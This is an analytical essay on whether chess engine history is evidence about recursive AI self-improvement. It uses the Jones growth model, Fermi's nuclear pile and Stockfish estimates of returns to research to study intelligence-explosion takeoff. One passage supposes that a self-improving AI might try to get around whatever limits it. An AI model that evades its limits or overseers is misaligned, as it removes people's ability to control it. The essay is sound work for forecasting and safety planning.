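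The line between data and method is not perfectly sharp. DeepMind used an automatic procedure called Bayesian optimisation to adjust AlphaGo Zero's search settings, which are arguably part of the method. But the procedure did not depend on AlphaGo Zero's skill at Go. A practical test for telling the two loops apart is whether a much stronger engine would have produced better training methods sooner. For SPSA, AlphaZero and NNUE, it appears that a stronger engine would not have done so, except indirectly, by attracting more people and money.

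The premise about exogenous inputs therefore needs to be narrower. Stronger engines increased the supply of good training data, but not the research effort that went into better methods. This is enough to support the reply's central point, that chess never tested a research loop, but not to dismiss everything that happened in games as irrelevant to takeoff.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

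Yudkowsky has used a game-playing program as evidence about takeoff, even though the program did no AI research. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) returned to his earlier argument with the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI system could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world, or "foom". AlphaGo Zero had just reached a superhuman level at Go after three days of self-play, without learning from human games.

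Yudkowsky thought this favored his side. Hanson had put more weight on accumulated knowledge about each task than on what he called architecture, the basic design of a system. AlphaGo Zero used none of the knowledge that Go players had built up over centuries, yet it played better than earlier versions that had used it. Hanson also expected AI to depend on many specialized parts from many companies, which would keep any one laboratory from getting far ahead. AlphaGo Zero was simpler than its predecessors, and one laboratory had built it.

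Progress was also fast. In about two years, computer Go had gone from programs that couldn't come close to beating a professional to programs far stronger than any human. In Yudkowsky's words, "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He acknowledged that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against such rapid progress.

Hanson accepted that AI often improves quickly at narrow tasks, but replied that the dispute was about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the economy. He compared AlphaGo Zero to methods for sorting lists or fitting lines to data, which are also simple, general and superhuman at what they do. Such tools had not produced anything close to human-level general AI, and he expected broad systems to need complicated combinations of many tools. He therefore thought one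 more simple tool was little evidence either way.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson adopted the rule that a record without recursive self-improvement can provide no evidence. Yudkowsky argued that such records can show how fast capabilities grow. Hanson thought AlphaGo Zero showed little because Go is narrow, not because the program lacked a research loop. In *How Different AGI Software*, an earlier response to Yudkowsky about computer Go, he had said that single innovations sometimes matter a great deal but that most value comes from many small ones. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, examples of big, "lumpy" innovations that greatly improved a system could change his view.

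NNUE added about 93 rating points at once, or about 1.7 years of progress at the Swedish list's long-run average of 54 points a year. The jump was noticeable but modest, and it affected only one narrow skill.

The three days reported for AlphaGo Zero and the four hours for AlphaZero cover only the training of a single program. They leave out the years of human work that made such short training possible, including designing the method and building Google's chips. AlphaZero passed through the whole range of human chess ability within hours, but it finished only about 100 points ahead of Stockfish 8, which programmers had improved over many years. A single system can therefore improve extremely fast while the best performance of any system rises much less.

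### Engine code written by language models

Language models can now do some of the programming that used to require people. In July 2025, in Matovic's forum discussion *ChatGPT usage in computer chess?*, the programmer Jost Triller described an experiment in which language models had written about 500 possible changes to Stockfish's code. A few had passed the short test on Fishtest, and by early August one had also passed the long test, which took 321,012 games.

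In those games, the changed version won 82,891 and lost 81,995, a gain of about one rating point. Triller's scripts managed the code and sent the changes to OpenBench, another system for testing engines. He then submitted the successful changes to Fishtest by hand. Matovic remarked that the low success rate looked like trial and error, and Triller answered that humans do the same, "just with a better success ratio".

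The contributor guide for Stockfish 17 has no section on AI-written code, but its general rules still limit what a language model can contribute without human help. Contributors should keep changes small and test one idea at a time. Passing the tests does not guarantee acceptance, because the project reviews each change before adding it.

Language models have also written whole engines. *Sable 1.6* (Hogarth, 2026) describes an engine that Hogarth built in about a week, with code by Anthropic's model Claude. He designed the approach and ran the training and testing on his own computers. He claims a rating of about 3200 on the CCRL scale, well above any human but about 450 points below Stockfish.

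*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) examined chess engines built in many programming languages by coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs. In mainstream languages, the agents' own estimates of their engines' ratings rose during a session and levelled off at around 2000 to 2200, though these estimates are less reliable than ratings from independent matches. The agents were doing a simple version of an engine developer's work, and in some sessions an agent undid a change after finding that it had weakened the engine.

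In the discussion of Sable, another participant described having language models take turns trying to improve the same engine, each starting with its predecessor's code. Some models used statistical tests to check their changes, as Stockfish's developers do, while another ignored the testing tools. The participant planned to continue until the current models stopped making progress, and then try newer ones. This approach looks more like research than self-play does, because the models can change the engine's methods as well as its numbers.

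But the ability to do this work comes from general training in programming, not from strength at chess. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), language models played against versions of Stockfish with limited strength. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about level with a version set to an Elo rating of 2200, even with a list of candidate moves to choose from. Several other models did little better than a random player against a version set to 1320. At full strength, Stockfish plays far better than all of these models, but it cannot write code.

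A language model is an outside input to chess engine development, much like a faster processor. A better model may lead to a better engine, but that engine doesn't help anyone build the next model. If language models become much more useful to engine developers, chess ratings could rise faster even though chess still has no research loop. Such a loop would require the models to help improve themselves, as a coding agent could by editing its own software.

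## How would a feedback loop change the growth curve?

Chess engines supplied data for their own training, but they did none of the research that produced better training methods. A model from economics can be used to estimate how much difference research by the engines could have made. In the original model, progress depends only on outside inputs. Adding one term turns it into a model of a research loop.

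### Progress without a loop

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. Erdil and colleagues later applied it to Stockfish. The Jones law is

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

Here A is software efficiency, which doubles when a program needs half as much computation to play equally well. I is the research input, such as the number of programmers or the number of tests they run. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra input helps at a given moment, and is often below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder further progress becomes as A rises, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

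Erdil and colleagues estimated that β is 0.476 and λ is 0.392 for Stockfish. With these values, doubling the research input raises the growth rate by 31 percent, because 2^0.392 is about 1.31. Doubling A lowers the growth rate by 28 percent, because 2^(−0.476) is about 0.72. To keep the growth rate constant, the research input has to rise about 2.3-fold each time A doubles.

The growth rates here are rates at a given moment, like a speedometer reading. Because growth compounds, a quantity growing at a constant rate of 55 percent a year is 73 percent larger after a year.

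Now suppose that the research input grows at a steady rate g, for reasons that have nothing to do with A. For small changes, a 1 percent rise in I raises I^λ by about λ percent, and a 1 percent rise in A lowers A^(−β) by about β percent. If A is growing at a rate a, the right-hand side of the Jones law therefore changes at a rate of λg − βa. When a is low, this is positive and growth speeds up. When a is high, it is negative and growth slows down. Growth settles where the two effects cancel, at λg = βa, which gives

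a = (λ/β) × g = r × g.

The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research, the long-run percentage gain in efficiency for each 1 percent increase in research input. With the Stockfish values, r is about 0.825, so research input that grows by 10 percent a year eventually produces efficiency growth of about 8 percent a year. The constant θ affects the height of the curve but not the long-run growth rate of A.

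If the input stops growing, g is zero and A's growth rate falls towards zero, although A keeps rising. A technology can therefore improve exponentially for decades only if people keep putting exponentially more effort into it.

### Adding the loop

In a research loop, the research input depends partly on the technology itself. The simplest way to write this is

I = E × A^κ.

E is the exogenous input, such as human programmers. The exponent κ (kappa) is the loop strength, the percentage by which effective research input rises when software efficiency rises by 1 percent. If κ is 0, A^κ stays at 1 however large A becomes, so there is no loop.

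If κ is 1, doubling efficiency doubles the effective research input. This could happen if AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, because systems that needed half as much computation could do twice as much work. The loop might be stronger if the systems also became more skilled. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes both effects, with AI systems expanding the effective research workforce as they become faster and more skilled.

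Putting this input into the Jones law gives

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(λκ − β).

With E fixed, only the last factor changes. If λκ is greater than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as A rises. Dividing both sides of that condition by β gives

r × κ > 1.

A 1 percent gain in efficiency adds κ percent to the research input, which in the long run adds r × κ percent to efficiency. If r × κ is more than 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one. This is self-sustaining acceleration, progress that speeds up even when all exogenous inputs stay fixed. If r × κ is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate, and if it is less than 1, growth slows down.

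If E grows at a rate g instead, the total research input grows at g + κa, because the loop contributes κa. In the long run, a must equal r times this total:

a = r × (g + κa), so a = r × g / (1 − r × κ).

This holds only when r × κ is below 1. Above that, growth never settles at a constant rate. The formula adds up the rounds of the loop. Outside inputs produce growth of r × g, the loop adds a fraction r × κ of that, then the same fraction of what it just added, and so on. The loop doubles long-run growth if the fraction is one half and multiplies it by ten if the fraction is nine tenths.

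In his 2008 essay *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky thought a gradual takeoff unlikely because it would require "an exactly right law of diminishing returns", which he compared to flying through a keyhole. In the Jones model, this requirement holds if outside inputs are fixed, since only r × κ = 1 gives steady growth. If outside inputs grow steadily, every value of r × κ below 1 leads to steady growth, so a gradual takeoff is possible under a much wider range of conditions.

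### The same condition in terms of AI capability

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that has the same form. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- the returns to research, which correspond to r
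- the percentage rise in research effort from a 1 percent rise in AI capability
- the percentage rise in AI capability from a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency, their equivalent of A.

The loop strength κ is the product of the last two. If a 1 percent gain in efficiency raised capability by 2 percent, and each 1 percent of capability raised research effort by 0.4 percent, κ would be 0.8. A loop could be weak if software became much more efficient without becoming more capable, or more capable without becoming more useful to researchers. The second happened in chess, where a more capable engine added almost nothing to research effort.

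Capability has no natural unit, but this doesn't affect κ. On a different scale, the same gain in efficiency might count as 4 percent more capability instead of 2. Each percent of capability would then add half as much research effort, and the product would still be 0.8.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish this kind of acceleration from the automation of research, which Good thought would be enough to set off an intelligence explosion. But if automated research gives a κ of 1 and r is 0.825, their product is below 1, and progress would slow without growing outside inputs, even though machines were doing all the research.

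### A worked example

The table below uses the Stockfish values of β and λ and a starting growth rate of 55 percent a year. Since chess had no research loop, the values of κ are made up. The results illustrate the formulas and are not forecasts for chess or AI. Outside inputs are fixed in the middle three columns and grow at 23 percent a year in the last.

| κ | r × κ | Growth rate after a tenfold gain in A | Years for the first tenfold gain | Years for the second tenfold gain | Long-run growth rate if outside inputs grow |
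|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18% | 7.6 | 22.8 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% | 5.9 | 11.2 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.83 | 45% | 4.6 | 5.6 | 108% |
| 1.5 | 1.24 | 71% | 3.7 | 2.9 | keeps rising |

After a tenfold gain, the growth rate is 55 percent multiplied by 10^(λκ − β). Without a loop, the exponent is −0.476 and the multiplier is about 0.33, so growth falls to 18 percent. When κ is 1, the exponent is −0.084 and growth falls only to 45 percent. When κ is 1.5, the exponent is 0.112 and growth rises to 71 percent. Growth switches from slowing down to speeding up at a κ of about 1.21, which is 1/r.

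A loop too weak to sustain acceleration can still have a large effect. After 20 years with fixed outside inputs, A would be about 47 times its starting value without a loop and about 2,400 times with a κ of 1. Growth slows in both cases, but much more gradually with the loop.

When κ is 1.5, each tenfold gain takes about 77 percent as long as the one before. Any number of such gains would take no more than about 16 years in total, so the formula makes A infinite by then. No real program can be infinitely efficient, so the formula must stop applying before that point.

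The last column is calculated as r × g / (1 − r × κ). When κ is 1, this is about 19 percent (0.825 × 23 percent) divided by 0.175, or 108 percent. Because the divisor is small, the result is very sensitive to r. Raising r from 0.825 to 0.9 would almost double long-run growth, to 207 percent.

The long-run behavior can also take many years to appear. Starting from 55 percent, growth with a κ of 1 would still be below 80 percent after ten years. Without a loop, it would have fallen to about 26 percent by then.

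### One past, several futures

All the futures in the table could follow the same past. If only humans had worked on a technology for 50 years, and there were perfect records of its efficiency and the research that went into it, a statistician could work out θ, β and λ exactly. Suppose the technology then began to contribute to its own research in the 51st year. The first 50 years would look the same whether κ turned out to be 0.5, 1 or 1.5, because κ was zero throughout them, and another 50 years of such records would not help the statistician predict it.

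The chess record has the same gap, so it cannot show how strong a research loop would be. It may still help measure r, which determines how strong a loop must be to cause acceleration. If r is 0.825, acceleration requires a κ above 1.21, but if r were 2, κ would only need to exceed 0.5.

Yudkowsky describes a 2001 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil about a graph of Moore's Law, the trend for computing power to double about every 18 months. Kurzweil had extended the trend to a time when a $1,000 computer would be as powerful as a billion human brains. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to expect the same pace once minds with that much computing power existed. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going.

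Yudkowsky notes that Kurzweil gave this answer on the spot and may since have changed his mind. In the Jones model, the trend could continue unchanged after a research loop began, but only if growth in outside inputs slowed just enough to offset the loop. The past trend gives no reason to expect such a slowdown.

### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky's illustration uses the first nuclear pile, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Its k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, plays the same role as r × κ.

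Fermi had calculated that the reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks. His team held the reaction back with neutron-absorbing rods while they added layer 57, then pulled one rod out in steps. At first, the neutron count rose after each step and then levelled off. Before the last step, Fermi predicted that it would "climb and continue to climb". It did, doubling every two minutes until he had the reaction shut down 28 minutes later.

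In that last stage, k was 1.0006. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, when short-lived fission products decayed. Without them, k would have been 0.9946, and the reaction would have died down. If k had been 1.0006 with no delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast as it did. A reaction grows only if k is above 1, and its speed depends on both k and how long each round takes.

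Yudkowsky points out that assuming neutron levels would keep following their past trend could have been disastrous. Fermi was safe because he understood what was happening inside the pile. But the pile also gave more warning than chess could, because it had a weak chain reaction before k reached 1, while chess engines had no weak research loop to measure. The level at which a weak reaction settles is proportional to 1/(1 − k). Raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 makes that level five times higher, so measurements can show that k is approaching 1.

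Yudkowsky doesn't expect anyone to predict an intelligence explosion as precisely as Fermi predicted the behavior of his nuclear pile, because researchers understand much less about how to improve thinking than Fermi did about uranium. He hopes only to answer broader questions, such as whether self-improving AI could pass the threshold. He notes that, unlike uranium bricks, an AI might try to get around whatever was limiting it.

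### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky's other illustration starts from Moore's Law. Suppose human researchers, who always think at the same speed, double the speed of computers every 18 months. Now suppose the researchers run on those computers. After the first doubling, they think twice as fast, so the next 18 months' worth of research takes nine months, and the doubling after that takes four and a half. The times for all the doublings add up to 36 months, by which point computers would be infinitely fast.

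In the Jones model, each doubling takes 2^(β − λκ) times as long as the one before. Yudkowsky's numbers correspond to a β of 0 and a λκ of 1, so each doubling takes half as long. A β of 0 means that faster chips are no harder to improve than slower ones. If β were 0.5 and λκ stayed at 1, the first three doublings would take 18, about 13 and 9 months, and the total for all doublings would approach five years. If β were 1, every doubling would take 18 months. If β were 1.5, the first three would take 18, about 25 and 36 months, because the difficulty would grow faster than the researchers' speed.

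Yudkowsky calls this extrapolation naive and does not treat it as a numerical estimate. He accepts that growth might not follow this curve even roughly before reaching physical limits. He still thinks research should go substantially faster if researchers can use their discoveries to speed up their own thinking.

His stronger argument is that if the difficulty of improving chips had risen fast enough to prevent an intelligence explosion, human engineers should have managed only slower-than-exponential progress, which is not what happened. But this follows only if research effort stayed constant, and Intel's grew exponentially. In the Jones model, such growth produces exponential progress even when r is well below 1. So the exponential progress in chips doesn't, on its own, rule out difficulty rising fast enough to make a feedback loop fizzle.

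He has other evidence about chips. Their speed doubled in less time than Intel's investment did, which suggests an r above 1, though dividing one growth rate by the other gives only a rough estimate.

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky doubted that any mathematics could predict a takeoff's course quantitatively, because real progress would include sudden jumps, bottlenecks and insights, and recursion would amplify them. A reader objected that this uncertainty undermined his own claim that a gradual takeoff was unlikely. The objection has merit because his claim depends on how quickly returns diminish.

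### What the model leaves out

In these formulas, β, λ and κ never change, A has no upper limit, and more of one input can always make up for a shortage of another. Real research is unlikely to meet all three conditions.

Some kinds of improvement have a low ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency, further research can at most double that efficiency.

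A self-improving system can also run out of useful changes. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, an online exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky gives the example of compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions. An optimizing compiler can process its own code and become faster, but the faster version makes the same optimizations as before, so repeating the process brings no further gain.

Progress can stall even if only one part of the work is hard to improve. Suppose a program has two steps that each take 50 hours, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, and making it 100 times as efficient cuts the total to 50.5. The whole program can never become more than twice as efficient, because the other step still takes 50 hours. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a "growth spurt", in which the condition for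 acceleration holds for a while and then fails.

The supply of chips may limit progress in a similar way. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a loop that improves software while hardware stays fixed. The two main obstacles they identify are that fixed computing power limits how many experiments AI researchers can run at once, and that training each new generation of AI could take months. They think better algorithms might ease both problems, because past improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient.

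Some algorithms may also help only on larger computers, a possibility Christiano raised for chess engines. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect until T grows.

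The delay between rounds matters too, as it did in the nuclear pile. In the Jones model, any gain in A adds to research at once. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time per round rapidly approaches zero. If every round took at least three months, at most 40 rounds would fit into ten years. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but it would not become infinite in a finite time.

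The model also treats research input as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research it produces per unit of computing power. More efficient software would then provide more automated researchers, but they wouldn't necessarily be able to do tasks that AI couldn't do before.

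Other factors the model omits could make progress faster. Better AI may bring in revenue that pays for more chips, so the input E would depend partly on AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues show that economic loops like this can produce acceleration even when the research loop is too weak to do so on its own.

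## What can chess still tell us about the returns to research?

Whether a research loop accelerates depends on the product of r, the returns to research, and κ, the strength of the loop. Chess history provides no measurement of κ because chess engines never did research. But it includes a long record of people improving engines through research, which might be used to estimate r. If AI research responds to effort in a similar way, that estimate would have some bearing on recursive self-improvement.

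People drew pessimistic conclusions from chess long before anyone estimated r. They looked instead at how ratings respond to computing power.

### Exponential inputs and linear ratings

The chess record seems to support the pessimistic view that Yudkowsky described, in which a self-improving AI gains less from each round of improvement and soon stalls.

A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (last updated in January 2018) uses the record to question Good's intelligence explosion. Its graph of chess ratings since the 1980s shows a remarkably straight line, although computing capacity and algorithm performance both grew exponentially over those years. The writer then supposes that designing machines is like playing chess, so that exponential improvements in a machine's intelligence bring only linear improvements in its ability to design other machines.

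In the post's model, intelligence M increases at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

increase in M per year = c × log M,

where c is a constant. Raising M from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the rate, because the logarithm of 10,000 is twice that of 100. Over a long time T, M grows roughly like T × log T. With natural logarithms, T × log T is about 460 when T is 100 and about 6,900 when T is 1,000, so ten times as long brings only 15 times as much intelligence. Growth at a constant pace would have brought ten times as much, so self-improvement has added very little.

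The writer accepts that nobody knows whether machine design is like this, but finds it very plausible given the study of computational complexity, and thinks the burden of proof lies with those who expect an explosion. The argument succeeds as an answer to Good, who thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, because the model is a consistent case in which it doesn't. The argument is much weaker as evidence about what would actually happen.

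One problem is that the graph shows how well engines play as computers and algorithms improve, while a research loop depends on how much better the next engine becomes when its designers improve. In this record, the designers were always people. The post mentions a more relevant trend, the exponential growth in the performance of algorithms. Engine design produced that growth, and it didn't slow to linear growth.

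The straight line also depends on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. If one player is rated D points above another, the ratio of their expected scores is 10^(D/400) to 1. A 400-point lead means a ratio of 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead means 100 to 1. An engine that gains 50 points a year therefore multiplies its ratio against a fixed opponent by about 1.33 each year, or by about 5,600 over 30 years. The same record is linear in Elo points and exponential in score ratios. Elo points are convenient for predicting results, but they don't show how useful a gain in ability would be to a designer.

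The model's conclusion also depends on an assumption unrelated to chess, that a designer of given ability adds a fixed amount to M each year. Chip engineers under Moore's Law added a fixed percentage instead. If the percentage growth rate of M, rather than its absolute increase, is proportional to log M, then log M grows exponentially. If log M doubles every ten years, M goes from 100 to 10,000 in the first decade and to 100 million in the second. If improvements also become harder to find as M rises, growth eventually slows again. The same graph of chess ratings is compatible with all of these outcomes.

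The argument does give one way a loop could be weak. If research skill rose only with the logarithm of software efficiency, κ would shrink towards zero as efficiency rose. Chess can't show whether research skill behaves like this, but comparing the research that went into engines with the resulting gains in efficiency could provide evidence about r.

### Estimating r from Stockfish's tests

Erdil and colleagues made this comparison for Stockfish. They needed one history of software efficiency and another of research input.

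For efficiency, they took the rating gains that Stockfish's developers had measured and worked out how much extra computing power would have produced the same gains. Following the relation between speed and rating in Stockfish's documentation, they used the conversion

efficiency factor = e^(D/143),

where D is the gain in rating points. A gain of about 99 points counts as a doubling. The 93 points from Stockfish's first neural network count as a factor of about 1.9, as if every computer running the engine had become almost twice as fast. This gave them 255 data points. They describe the record as covering 2013 to 2024, but they list the data as retrieved in July 2023, so it probably ends there.

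They measured research input by the number of tests Fishtest completed each day, averaged over the previous 30 days. They then looked for the values of β and λ in the Jones law that best fit the two histories. λ would be high if progress sped up whenever testing increased, and β would be high if the same amount of testing brought smaller percentage gains as Stockfish became more efficient.

Progress in the real record is uneven, so they fitted a version of the law in which research sets the typical pace but individual gains vary at random. They also allowed for occasional large jumps, because otherwise the arrival of neural networks in 2020 would have distorted the results. Repeating the fit 100 times on resampled data gave standard errors of 0.066 for β (0.476), 0.079 for λ (0.392) and 0.15 for their ratio, r (0.825).

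If the errors follow a bell curve, the 90 percent interval for r runs from about 0.58 to 1.07. With returns like Stockfish's, self-sustaining acceleration would therefore require a κ between about 0.93 and 1.7. Full automation of research on a fixed stock of chips might bring κ to 1, which would probably be too low. But on the same assumption about errors, there is about a 12 percent chance that r is above 1, in which case a κ of 1 would be enough.

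Chess is unusually good for this purpose because testing and efficiency did not simply rise together. Erdil and colleagues tried the same method on US productivity from 1948 to 2014. The number of researchers and the level of productivity both climbed steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, so they could hardly distinguish the effect of more research from that of rising difficulty. For that purpose, the 67 years of data provided only about as much information as three independent observations. They could not even confirm that research affected productivity at all.

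For Stockfish, the data favored a model in which testing contributes to progress. If testing had no influence, an improvement in fit this large would occur by chance only about four times in 1,000. Erdil and colleagues also fitted both versions of the model to the first 80 percent of the data and checked them against the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the version that included testing as under the one that left it out. They describe this evidence as weaker than they would like and think that a different model or additional controls could overturn the result.

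### Why a simpler estimate gives 2.4

A quicker way to estimate r is to divide the growth of efficiency by the growth of research input. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent, which gives an r of about 2.4. If κ is 1, that would put chess far above the threshold for acceleration.

Dividing efficiency growth by growth in testing gives r only if efficiency growth has settled at its long-run rate. If r is 0.825, testing that grows by 23 percent a year supports long-run efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year. Efficiency can grow faster than that for many years while relatively easy improvements remain, and during that time the ratio overstates the long-run returns to research.

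Later versions of Stockfish offer a rough check. If r were 2.4, efficiency should have kept growing by 55 percent a year for as long as testing kept growing at the same pace. In Pohl's matches, Stockfish 19 leads Stockfish 16, released about three years earlier, by 94 points. By the same conversion, efficiency nearly doubled over that period, growing about 22 percent a year. A slowdown like this would be expected if the lower estimate were right. But the testing effort may have changed, and frequent draws reduce rating gaps between very strong engines, so the check favors the lower estimate without confirming it.

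### Other kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four other fields, but with much less data. For each field, they had only one average rate of progress and a count of the people who had published papers on the subject. They began with a wide range of possible values for r, with a median of 1 and a 90 percent interval from 0.027 to 37.5, and used the single observation to narrow it. Two of the fields, SAT solvers and linear programming, are old problems in computing. SAT solvers look for a way to make a complicated logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best way to allocate resources under constraints. The other two fields are branches of machine learning.

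| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Estimate of r | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | varies | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

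All four estimates are above 1, but the intervals for three of the fields extend well below it. SAT solvers are the exception, but their rate of progress is a rough inference. Erdil and colleagues took a published statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and combined it with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

The Stockfish results are a further reason for caution. With only one average growth rate per field, nobody can tell whether growth had settled, and the new estimates stay close to those from simple division. For computer vision, division gives 1.45 and the full method gives 1.44. In chess, where the data were good enough to check, division gave a figure almost three times too high. If the other fields were in a similar early phase, the true r could be below 1 for all of them except SAT solvers.

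Some of the figures also measure a different kind of efficiency from the one that matters for the loop, which is how much computation AI systems need to run. The computer vision figure measures the computation needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a system needs to learn. Better training efficiency may lead to systems that need less computation to run, but not necessarily in the same proportion.

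### How others have used the estimate

People have drawn quite different conclusions from the same figure. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the estimates, gives the most weight to Stockfish in its summary for general readers, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, because the Stockfish data are the best. It concludes that the result is "some weak evidence against 'foom'" if AI research is anything like research on chess engines. For software in general, it thinks an r above 1 is very plausible but not established.

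This is an exception to the claim that chess provides no evidence about recursive self-improvement. Someone who had expected an r of 2 or 3 for software research should have become somewhat less confident that a self-improvement loop would accelerate on fixed hardware. The evidence is weak, but the chess record provides it even though engines did none of the research.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, use the estimate to support planning for acceleration. The paper sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from highly capable AI. One of its five core assumptions is that automated research could plausibly start a runaway feedback loop, leaving people little time to react to new problems. They treat software research as perhaps the best stand-in for AI research, cite the 0.83 for chess and the higher medians elsewhere,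 and conclude that returns high enough for such a loop remain plausible.

Shah and colleagues need to show only that a runaway loop is likely enough to justify preparing for one. A 12 percent chance would meet that standard, though it would be too low to predict that a loop will happen. They also point out that the calculation treats research as purely intellectual work, which makes a loop look too likely if progress also needs large experiments. On the other hand, it holds the supply of chips fixed, when the supply would probably grow and make a loop more likely.

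Growth in hardware can substantially lower the r needed for acceleration. Erdil and colleagues describe a simple economy in which output pays for more machines and the machines contribute to research. Growth in this economy accelerates if r + α is greater than 1, where α is the percentage rise in output from a 1 percent rise in the stock of machines. With an α of 0.3, an r of 0.825 would be enough. An estimate of r slightly below 1 is therefore much stronger evidence against acceleration through software alone than against acceleration in general.

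Some of the same researchers later built *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), a larger model of how AI might automate the economy. They assume that software efficiency follows the Jones law, with spending on research as the input. Under that law, with a κ of 1, software progress on fixed hardware would slow down if r took the chess estimate of 0.825, but speed up if it took the median for any of the four other fields. *GATE* also includes physical limits on efficiency, so even high returns can't produce endless acceleration.

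### What a Fishtest test measures

All of these uses depend on the number of tests being a good measure of research. A completed test shows that someone had an idea, wrote the code and obtained enough computing power to try it, but not how good the idea was or how long it took. A careful redesign of the search counts the same as a small change to one constant, and a test that stops early counts the same as one that runs for 300,000 games.

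Counting only work that passed through Fishtest leaves out research done elsewhere, such as the shogi programmers' work on neural networks, which contributed to Stockfish's largest jump. Erdil and colleagues discuss this as a choice between narrow and broad measures. For chess, a narrow measure might count the people working on leading engines, and a broad one all researchers working on game-playing programs. The narrow measure usually grows faster in a young field because it starts from almost nothing.

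Errors of this kind directly affect the estimate of r. If the true research input had always grown twice as fast as the number of tests, r would be about 0.41 instead of 0.825. If it had grown half as fast, r would be 1.65. The standard error of 0.15 doesn't include this uncertainty, because it is calculated as if the test counts were the correct input.

The tests also combine human work with computing power, which matters for a self-improvement loop with fixed hardware. A thousand automated programmers could suggest many more changes to Stockfish, but Fishtest could not try them all without more computers. The value of 0.825 measures the return when ideas and testing capacity grow together, so the return to extra programmers alone is probably lower.

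*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* raises the same problem for AI research. By its figures, a 1 percent increase in computing power raises research output about twice as much as a 1 percent increase in research labor. Counting labor alone cuts the effective returns to about a third of their value, which puts them below 1. If the same split applied to Fishtest, the return to programmers alone would be about 0.28, and acceleration would require a κ of more than 3.6. Nobody has measured the split for chess, so these two numbers only illustrate how much it could matter.

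### When progress attracts effort

The method also assumes that changes in testing cause changes in progress, but the causation may run the other way. Volunteers might have lent more computers in 2020 because they expected neural networks to bring quick gains. Testing and progress would then have risen together even if the extra tests achieved little, and the estimate of λ, and therefore of r, would be too high. If developers instead run more tests when good ideas become scarce, heavy testing will coincide with slow progress, and the estimate will be too low.

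Economists usually deal with this by finding something that changes the input for unrelated reasons. If a fault had taken half of Fishtest's computers offline for several months, for example, researchers could have compared progress before, during and after. Erdil and colleagues looked for something similar, but found nothing that both had enough data and could convincingly be said to affect progress only through testing. They think the problem could overturn their finding that testing influenced the pace of progress.

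### Do the ratings exaggerate progress?

Matches between new and old versions of Stockfish tend to show larger rating gaps than matches against a varied field. From version 3 to version 13, Stockfish gained 631 points in the project's own tests but 379 on the CCRL list, which includes many other engines.

Taken at face value, the difference would substantially lower the estimate of r. At 99 points per doubling, 631 points equal 6.4 doublings of efficiency, while 379 points equal only 3.8. If the number of doublings were too high by the same proportion throughout the record, r would be too, and its correct value would be about 0.5.

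That correction is probably too large, because the value of a doubling in computing power was also measured in matches between copies of Stockfish. If such matches inflate the gains from faster hardware as much as those from better software, the two errors cancel out. A direct comparison avoids the problem. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, which is five doublings. Reducing r in proportion gives about 0.65. The games in that comparison were very fast, though, and the result might differ in slower ones.

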